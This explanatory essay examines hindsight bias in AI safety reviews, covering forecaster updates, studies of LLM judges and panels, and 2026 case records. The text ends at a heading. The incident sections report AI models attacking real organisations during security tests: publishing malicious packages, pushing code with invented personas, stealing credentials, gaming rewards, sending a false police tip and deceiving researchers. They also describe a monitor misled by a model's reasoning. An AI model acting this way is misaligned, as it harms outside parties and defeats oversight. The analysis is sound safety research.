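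Forecasters seem to be learning slowly about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same AI experts and superforecasters on its monthly panel twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. On a scale where 8 is a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

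The second survey also asked what length of software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, a new result put it at 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert predicted by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

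Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, gives a plausible explanation of why his own forecasts adjusted slowly. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that he had often put his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and that he corrected this by the end of 2025. He gave this explanation after the results were known, and splitting the difference may have been reasonable when nobody knew which trend would last.

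Other forecasters have reversed direction. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, moved their dates only slightly earlier again. A single reversal could mean that they overreacted, or the news could have been slow one year and fast the next. The question about AI's importance in 2040 has had only one revision so far, which is too few to show a pattern.

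None of these surveys had a comparison group that answered again without hearing the surprising result, so nobody can separate the effect of the surprise from that of everything else people learned in the meantime. A good forecasting record doesn't show whose risk estimates to believe, since accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term catastrophe. The outbreak forecasts may never be usefully tested. If 2028 passes without such an outbreak, the original 0.3% will have a Brier score of 0.000009 and the revised 0.2% will have 0.000004, which is too small a difference to show which forecast was better.

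## AI models as reviewers

Some members of a review panel may now be language models, since developers use them to grade transcripts, classify failures and help write risk assessments. If a model has seen a surprising result, a company can get a second estimate by running it again from the start and leaving the result out. None of the forecasting surveys could do this with the same people, because nobody can unlearn a result.

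### How a model grades a case

The company prompts the model with the material to judge (such as the March test log), the criteria, and the answer format (a label, a score or a probability). Researchers call a model used this way an LLM (large language model) judge.

Whoever writes an AI judge's prompt decides whether the judge sees the outcome. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, sends the judge an agent's entire run in one request, so the judge can see how the run ended when it grades the first step. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, gives the judge only the information the agent had at each step, so the judge grades ex ante.

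A panel of AI models can combine its judgments in several ways. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three models from different developers because human experts could not have made more than 10,000 evaluations. Each model scored the diagnoses separately, and the researchers averaged the scores. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts computer code only if every model approves it. Models can also debate by reading and answering one another's judgments, or a separate model can read all the judgments and write the verdict.

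### The same case with and without its result

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a close equivalent of Fischhoff's experiments with language models. The models read 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible results, and estimated how likely each result was from the situation alone. In separate calls, they were told that a result had happened and instructed to set it aside when estimating how likely it had been beforehand.

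Fischhoff's students moved 9.2 points towards the reported result when he gave them a similar instruction. The four model setups in Jhang's main test moved slightly away from the reported result. The average shift was −3.17 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, −3.97 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort and −1.94 at low effort, and it was also negative for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Removing the instruction, while still asking for the earlier probability, raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 points and those of Flash at high effort by 0.85. By subtraction, Sonnet's estimate was then less than a point closer to the reported result than its foresight estimate, while Flash's was still about three points farther away. The estimates of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rose by 49.6 points without the instruction, a figure Jhang reports only descriptively. Perhaps the model answered as if asked whether the result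 had happened. A company using it as a reviewer could get opposite findings depending on whether the prompt included that one sentence.

Jhang also had models give five weighted estimates in one reply and averaged them, a little like a panel inside a single model. This moved Flash's bias at high effort from −3.99 points to +0.54, closer to zero. But it moved Sonnet's by only 1.75 points, so it isn't a general remedy.

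These results are encouraging, but they don't settle how models would judge the March release. The situations come from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and they describe everyday events, which are much simpler than a log with forty oddities. Jhang could not identify why the shifts were negative, and cites a 2026 clinical study by Matsuura and colleagues that did find shifts consistent with hindsight bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tested 20 models for 30 biases, includes another paired test, in which a model predicts other evaluators' estimates with or without being shown the true value.

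Outcome bias has been studied less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a similar fault called fallacy oversight, in which a judge overlooks bad reasoning because the final answer is right. But in *Judge AI* (2026), models ignored a legally irrelevant reason for sympathy that had influenced human judges in an earlier study of the same case. Models might likewise ignore a patient's death when rating a physician's decision, but nobody seems to have tested them on the heart-operation case.

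### Running the same reviewer twice

With a model, researchers can hold the reviewer constant and change only the outcome.

Suppose the company gives a model the March log and asks how likely a serious incident looked at the time. The estimates average 12% over fifty runs that leave out the break-in and 21% over fifty runs that mention it, so the individual shift is 9 points. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error on the shift is about 4 points, so the shift is unlikely to be chance. A third version, in which three quiet months followed the release, would show how much a good outcome lowers the estimate. This test covers only one log, so the company would need to repeat it with others before drawing conclusions about the reviewer.

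Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used paired runs to measure race and gender bias. They gave 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts included 520 versions that stated the person's race and gender and 65 that did not. The table shows how far, on average, each model's answers with this information were from its answers without it, measured in log-odds of a "yes".

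| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A gap of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%. The instructions partly reduced the average preference for some groups but moved individual answers further from the blinded ones. Jhang's small average shifts could likewise result from larger shifts in opposite directions that partly cancel out, so a company should check the gap in each case as well as the average.

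Christian and Mazor then let each model send a question, with the biasing facts removed, to a fresh copy of itself. The models mostly accepted the copy's answer, but they often didn't ask for one. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 asked in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests still contained a gendered pronoun. Having the company prepare the blinded version itself would be safer.

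Deleting the sentence about the break-in may not remove all the hindsight. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined test cases built from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. Removing the diagnosis had little or no effect on the simulated test results. But models found the diagnosis much more easily from text based on the summary than from a reconstruction of what doctors knew when the patient arrived. The researchers treat this difference as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since the two texts may differ in other ways.

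*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) shows how strongly the choice of facts can guide a reader. In 33 cases, researchers added a single fact to what a model had already read. The model was correct in 39% to 49% of cases when they added the fact that ranked first in hindsight, depending on how late they added it, and in 3% to 9% when they added a control fact. The researchers did not match the control facts for how informative they were, so the gap shows how much one well-chosen fact can do, not the effect of hindsight alone. If an investigator summarizes the March log in July, a model that isn't told about the break-in can still follow the investigator's hindsight, so the original log is a better input.

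### When the incident is in the training data

If the model's training data included news of the break-in, leaving the outcome out of the prompt doesn't make the run blind. The runs with and without the outcome may then give similar answers, and the company could mistake a biased reviewer for an unbiased one.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can set aside what they know about an outcome when instructed to. Nine models were given up to 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before every model's training data ended, and others happened after. If the instruction had worked, the models should have forecast both sets about equally well, but 52% of the original gap in accuracy remained.

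The older questions might have been easier, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better), although their scores were similar on questions whose answers neither could have seen. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics questions. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. A famous AI incident would probably be one of those events.

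Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether knowledge of later events affected its judgment. Models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the others (0.086 against 0.064 with direct answers), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. By contrast, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made a judge more resistant to every bias tested, including preferences for longer answers or those in a certain position. Reasoning may reduce biases like these without reducing the effect of knowing the outcome.

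A company can keep an AI reviewer from knowing how an incident turned out by using a model whose training data ended before the incident and turning off web search. The developer's stated cutoff date may not be precise enough, so *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models, measures where a model's knowledge ends in practice. For an old incident, the only models with an early enough cutoff may be too weak to understand the log. Disguising the case is less reliable. The audit cites finance research in which models still benefited from later knowledge after researchers hid the companies' names.

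### From juries to two effective votes

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge, showed less favoritism towards models from the judges' own families, and cost less than a seventh as much. Later research has weakened the case for panels, mainly because different models make the same mistakes.

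Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, using 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their majority answer counted as correct. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective number of independent votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

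On the main dataset *φ* was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and five would be equivalent to about two. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time.

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on the other two. But Kohli could identify the best judge only after scoring the answers, and it was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A company reviewing a release has no answer key, so it may not know which model to trust as a single judge.

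Adding more models to a panel helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were still worth only about two votes by the same kind of measure. However, replacing one or two members of a small panel improved both its diversity and its accuracy. The removed models were among the six most accurate and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, but the change helped because the strong models had been duplicating one another's judgments.

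*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying design. A company that picks the three most accurate models for its panel may therefore get less varied errors than it expects. If the models also share a hindsight bias, averaging their estimates will not remove it.

Correlation between reviewers' opinions should also weaken the amplifying effect of a majority vote. In the earlier example, the break-in raised each reviewer's chance of saying "unsafe" from 0.40 to 0.60, which raised the chance of an "unsafe" verdict from five independent reviewers by 37 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.391, the increase would be about 24 points under a beta-binomial model, a standard model for correlated votes. This estimate is inferred from the arithmetic, and the correlation comes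 from judgments about sentences rather than AI risk.

### Debate or a separate aggregator

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for models to work together. In a debate, a judge chose the better of two answers, a critic challenged the choice, and the judge could revise it over three rounds. In the other method, several models judged separately, and an aggregating model either picked one of their judgments or wrote its own.

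The researchers tested four models as judges on 480 pairs of answers from one benchmark and 439 from another. For each pair, they changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. The table gives DeepSeek-V3's results on the first benchmark.

| Change to the prompt | One judge | After one round of debate | Aggregator writing its own verdict from four judgments |
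|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 82% | 72% | 83% |
| Lengthen one answer | 75% | 69% | 77% |
| Say that most people prefer one answer | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Ask the judge to reason first | 88% | 76% | 87% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Consistency fell after the first round for every pairing of judge and critic, and further rounds did not reliably restore it. The aggregators' results stayed close to a single judge's, with an overall drop typically within two percentage points.

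That conclusion may be too strong. The measure counts verdict changes in any direction, and the prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. Some of the drop could therefore be due to debate making verdicts less stable in general. To measure that instability, researchers would need to rerun the debate on an unchanged prompt and see how often the verdict changes.

A critic without the bias had a better effect. When Ma and colleagues used a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers, GPT-4o-mini's consistency as judge rose from 79% when it judged alone to 82% after one round and 83% after three. Adding the same modified model to an aggregator's pool made little difference, apparently because the aggregator did not identify its judgment as the better one. A reviewer who doesn't know about the break-in might help more by arguing with informed reviewers than by submitting one opinion among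 several, though nobody has tested this.

Other people's opinions can influence models too. Telling a single judge that most people preferred one answer changed 22% to 31% of verdicts, depending on the model and benchmark. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic et al., 2026) found in 192,000 evaluations that including an earlier score in the prompt moved a judge's rating towards that score. News coverage of the break-in, or a colleague's harsh score, could therefore affect a model reviewer even if simply knowing that the break-in happened did not.

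No published study appears to have tested how knowing an outcome affects a panel of models, and inferring the effect from these other biases is risky. Unlike the order of two answers, a break-in gives a critic an argument for condemning the release. Debate might therefore amplify hindsight bias more than it amplifies a preference for the first answer. Alternatively, a good critic might point out that the argument depends on information that wasn't available at the time of the release.

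The experiment would be fairly easy to run because it wouldn't require recruiting thousands of people. Researchers could take 200 cases too recent to be in the models' training data and prepare each with and without its outcome. Five models judging every version alone would produce 2,000 judgments, and one debate per version would add 400 panel verdicts. Comparing how much the outcome shifts the individual judgments with how much it shifts the panel verdicts would show whether panels amplify or dampen the bias.

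## Case records from AI safety reviews

The July panel is invented, but two organisations faced a similar task in July 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable "frontier" models, each found that AI models had acted against real outside targets during security tests. Each then had to judge its own earlier decisions. In September, by contrast, OpenAI had to judge a model it had not yet released.

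The records of these cases show what people concluded and when. We can't tell from them whether a panel was more or less biased than its members, because nobody gave the same evidence to lone reviewers or to people who didn't know the outcome. The organisations involved also wrote most of the records.

### Who reviews frontier models

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee can reverse their decision. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities go to internal councils.

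These policies set out who has authority. To work out the decision scheme, a researcher would also need the members' private opinions from before each meeting. Where a group advises and an executive decides, a three-to-two split may matter less than how the chair describes it to the executive.

Some reviews happen on a schedule. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section for reviewing earlier development and deployment decisions. Scheduled reviews can cover uneventful releases as well as ones that went badly. Other reviews are much quicker. Before its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The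 most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

Outside bodies also review models. AISI tests them with some safety filters switched off to measure their maximum capabilities. Irregular, a company, builds and runs security tests for Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic gave it an initial eight weeks, allowed staff to share confidential information, and provided transcripts from outside the incident period. METR can therefore examine runs in which nothing went wrong, unlike a panel that receives only an incident report. It still knows the outcome, as does any reviewer who starts work because of an incident.

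The law can also make review depend on harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Most of the events it lists involve death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. The European Union's AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by its harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Under rules like these, two models could behave identically, and only the developer of the one that caused harm would have to file a report. The incidents of July 2026 injured nobody, so they probably fell outside California's reporting requirement.

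### Anthropic's two verdicts on the same attacks

| Date in 2026 | What happened, or what Anthropic judged |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| February | Anthropic judges the risk from Opus 4.6's own actions to be low but not negligible |
| April onwards | Three more models attack outside systems during tests, again unnoticed |
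| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic starts searching its own test records, stops its security tests and finds three incidents |
| July 30 | Anthropic calls them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure |
| August 31 | Anthropic blames both operational security and alignment |
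| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident and judges the models' behavior misaligned |

In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, so they did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded the target was real and stopped.

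The February judgment now looks embarrassing, because the January attack had already happened. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports it as a judgment about what models might do largely on their own initiative. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic had limited this kind of assessment to actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. One break-in during a test doesn't refute a low estimate of that risk. Another statement from the February report is easier to criticise, because important evidence was then unread in the company's own files. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, but Anthropic did not think this was "preventing us from learning about important alignment issues", as Upstox quotes it.

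Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. The July search covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved an attack on an outside organisation. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of 10,000 about a 36% chance. It would therefore be unfair to blame whoever read the sample. Critics can fairly question the sampling policy and whether a full search looked worthwhile in February.

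The change of verdict between July 30 and September 9 can't reveal hindsight bias, because Anthropic knew about the attacks on both dates. The main difference between the two dates was the evidence.

The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), relied on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing what the models saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the attack without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that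 the first report had relied too much on what the model said it believed. These experiments would be equally strong evidence if nobody had installed the package. The revision therefore looks like learning, although the extra attention after AISI's disclosure on August 4 may have affected its tone.

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, including what it takes for a model to hold a belief. The company published one joint assessment, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the dissenters thought the verdict was too harsh or too lenient.

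### A lucky stop

In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic, partly because the research model had stopped. It was the newest of the three models, and Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers later reran the model from earlier points in the same attack, it continued in most of the reruns, and Anthropic now says the original stop may have been luck.

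The July report had given the model some credit for a good outcome, much as students did for a physician whose patient survived. Reviewers can rarely correct this bias so directly. A company can put a model in the same situation fifty times and count how often it makes the same decision, but nobody can rerun the March team's meeting to see how often the team approves the release.

In the reruns, Anthropic also checked whether an existing monitor, itself a language model, would have caught the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. This was a paired test like those on AI judges, except that it varied the attacker's explanation instead of the outcome. The July report relied on the same claim that misled the monitor, so putting the monitor on a panel with the people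 who wrote the report would not have added an independent vote.

### Whether earlier documents contained a warning

With each model release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and behavior. By September, it had found two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, and could point to earlier cards that described milder versions of both. In one test, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices, which it had previously called unethical. Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials.

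After the attacks, these passages look like warnings, but the cards also contained reassuring results. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model behaved destructively in 18–25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Someone reading the card when it came out had reason to think recklessness was falling.

Training records are another place to look. Anthropic measured how often its models had argued their way around a rule late in training, and how often, in certain computer tasks, they had excused a risky or dishonest act because the setting was simulated. It also put the models through 150 runs of a simulated version of the July incidents. Here are the results for the four models with all three figures:

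| Model | Mild biased reasoning in training | "It's only a simulation" excuses in certain tasks | Severely harmful act in the simulated incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.089% | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.022% | 33% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the simulated incident, but it had the lowest rate of mild biased reasoning. Opus 5 made excuses about simulations more often than Mythos 5 but caused severe harm less than half as often. Mythos 5.1 made these excuses about a tenth as often as Opus 5 but caused severe harm no less often. Four models are too few to rule out a connection, and they trained on different mixes of tasks. Early in its training, Mythos 5 did stand out, making the excuses in 0.65% of these tasks. Still, comparing the models makes it much less clear that anyone could have seen the attack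 coming. An investigator who looked only at Mythos 5 might have concluded that anyone could, because they would have found plenty of excuses about simulations.

Anthropic describes what it missed more narrowly, saying it had never tested a security exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. It has since added such a test, which is justified whether or not anyone should have thought of it before.

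Some outsiders found the lesson more obvious. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argued the day after the July disclosure that security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. That standard at least existed before the attacks, and a sealed network would have prevented them. Yet Anthropic had been working on those fundamentals since early April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort did not cover tests run by outside companies. Whether that was careless depends on how the risk of those tests compared in April with the other risks the engineers were working on, which can't be determined from the attacks themselves.

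### A training choice that became a "mistake"

The nearest real equivalent to the March release is Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 during training. The first had trained on a few exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't complete a task, and the second had not. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

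Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake "stemming from imperfect information". That phrase suggests that the choice led to a worse result, not that it was unreasonable at the time. A review panel that took "mistake" to mean an unreasonable choice would be blaming the team based on results it didn't have when it decided.

Researchers later went back to a checkpoint midway through training and trained it on more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged 2.8 and Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. Because the exercises were a broader set than the first version had used, the experiment doesn't establish that the rejected version would have behaved much better in July, though it is good evidence for using the exercises in future models.

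Someone could still have reasonably objected to the original choice at the time, without knowing about the attacks. The tests weakly suggested that the second version was less safe, and Anthropic chose it largely because people preferred using it. Anthropic says it won't accept this sort of compromise as it trains more powerful models, so it has changed how much risk it will take as well as what it believes.

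### AISI and the tests with open internet access

AISI deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools, and judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models. Between July 25 and 28, it ran one security challenge 122 times with seven models. In nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour.

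AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, found no resulting harm but treated the incident as serious. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered its decision on internet access "quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also said it had not anticipated behavior this extensive and severe, and that other evaluators commonly used the same settings.

These statements are compatible, because AISI could have failed to foresee the particular attack and still have been too slow to reassess the general risk. Some evidence for the criticism predates the outcome, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, four days before the first of AISI's problem runs. But that attack began with an escape from a sealed environment, so its most obvious lesson was to seal environments better, and four days is a short time to rethink a testing policy. Following common practice is only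 a partial defence. Judge Learned Hand, whose formula for carelessness the jury experiments used, held in 1932 that an entire industry can lag behind reasonable caution.

The nine bad runs out of 43 were not independent evidence about Mythos 5, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. AISI traced most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single line of activity by one agent. A panel that treated every run as independent would move its estimate of the model's risk too far.

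On October 23, two organisations published separate investigations of this incident. One was Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which AISI (2026) notes Anthropic carried out independently. In the other, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

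This is the closest the public record comes to two panels judging one case. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models realised they were being tested. The agreement is weak evidence against hindsight bias, since both teams knew what Mythos 5 had done before they started. The disagreement may be more useful. Anthropic had already suggested in September that its training was responsible, the explanation that reflects best on it, though it had also warned that its simulations might not predict real-world behavior. People tend to see their own successes as predictable, so a second team with no stake in the training is a sensible check even if Anthropic turns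 out to be right.

That check depends on access to the model, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test a later Claude model before its release.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch because of safety concerns. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given.

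The reviewers judged this release ex ante. They knew the test results, but those were the evidence they were supposed to use, and there had been no public incident with this model to bias them. Earlier incidents may still have influenced them. Two months before, OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face. Suppose the company would have released a model with the same test results in June. By September its reviewers might have learned that such results predict real attacks, or they might just have been more afraid of another scandal. Written release criteria from before July would help distinguish these two explanations. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed criteria that OpenAI already had, hindsight isn't needed to explain the decision.

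When a company shelves a model, nobody will ever find out whether the decision prevented an incident. Suppose a company shelves five models, each with a 20% chance of causing a serious incident if released. On average, it prevents one serious incident and holds back four models that would have done no serious harm, but it can't tell which models were harmless. If people judge the company's board by incidents, the board gets no credit for the one it prevented and may get many complaints about the four harmless models.

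### Reviews of harmless behavior

The near-miss experiments suggest that organisations will treat bad conduct leniently when it happens to do no damage. The record from the second half of 2026 is more mixed.

| Incident | Known harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models attack outside systems in Anthropic's tests | Break-ins at several organisations and stolen credentials | Anthropic stopped its security tests, widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and brought in METR |
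| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act against real people in AISI's tests | None found | AISI ended the tests, published a report and searched old transcripts |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | Minimal | Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations |

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip saying that it might have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. The instructions ruled out purchases and destructive submissions but not filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the message as spam and that nobody investigated it.

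Anthropic disclosed the false tip on October 9, along with several other unintended actions, and rated them all much less severe than the July attacks. That rating may be right on conduct alone, since inventing a witness statement is less serious than spending hours breaking into a company. But a spam filter blocked the tip. If it had reached detectives and they had questioned an innocent person, Anthropic would probably have rated the same behavior more harshly. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable". That criticism is about Anthropic's monitoring and doesn't depend on what happened to the tip.

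In two of the three cases, conduct that did little or no harm led to substantial changes. But both disclosures came after OpenAI's, when companies and governments were already looking for this kind of behavior. The Record describes policymakers as rattled by the announcements and asking about liability and disclosure. Before July 21, similar conduct had gone unreviewed for months. Anthropic found its incidents because another company's models had attacked somebody, and neither of the two affected organizations it could reach at first had noticed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training and slowed some releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), though the risk that justified those steps had presumably existed in the spring.

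Anthropic acted on some problems before it knew of any attack. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. These decisions are good evidence that the company took such faults seriously without a bad outcome to prompt it, though in August, after the attacks, it chose which earlier decisions to describe.

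Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty training environments in use. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Looking back only at the environments that turned out to be faulty can't show whether the reviewers were careless, because it counts their wrong dismissals and leaves out the correct ones. If they dismissed 1,000 warnings and 950 really were false alarms, they were usually right, and stricter rules will take a lot of work for each fault they catch. If only 500 were false alarms, the reviewers were wrong half the time.

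AI companies can check uneventful cases on a scale that few hospitals or courts could match, because software keeps a transcript of nearly everything a model does. Anthropic's wider search used an automated scan to select 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. When iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had searched about 40,000 old transcripts.

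The reviewers used known outcomes to decide what to look for, so the searches could have missed other kinds of failure. Anthropic's scan, for example, began by looking for signs of internet access because that was how the known attacks had happened.

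## Which review procedures limit the effect of known outcomes

Warning people about hindsight bias takes little effort but seems to achieve very little. In one experiment, Fischhoff told participants that earlier participants had exaggerated how much they would have known, and asked them to "do everything you can to avoid this bias". Peters reports that this produced no significant improvement. A judge's warning didn't detectably help in the drawbridge experiment either. Gordon lists other methods that failed: paying people for accuracy, urging them to try harder, telling them they would have to answer for their judgments, and showing them their errors before they tried again. Gordon's explanation is that people who have seen how a cause led to an outcome can't unsee it, as with an optical illusion.

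A warning about hindsight may work better when it comes from someone arguing that the decision was reasonable. Stallard and Worthington had a defense lawyer warn mock jurors about 20/20 hindsight, and Peters counts the result as a success. If the lawyer's role helped, the July panel would gain more from hearing somebody defend the March decision than from a reminder by the chair.

### Listing how else things could have gone

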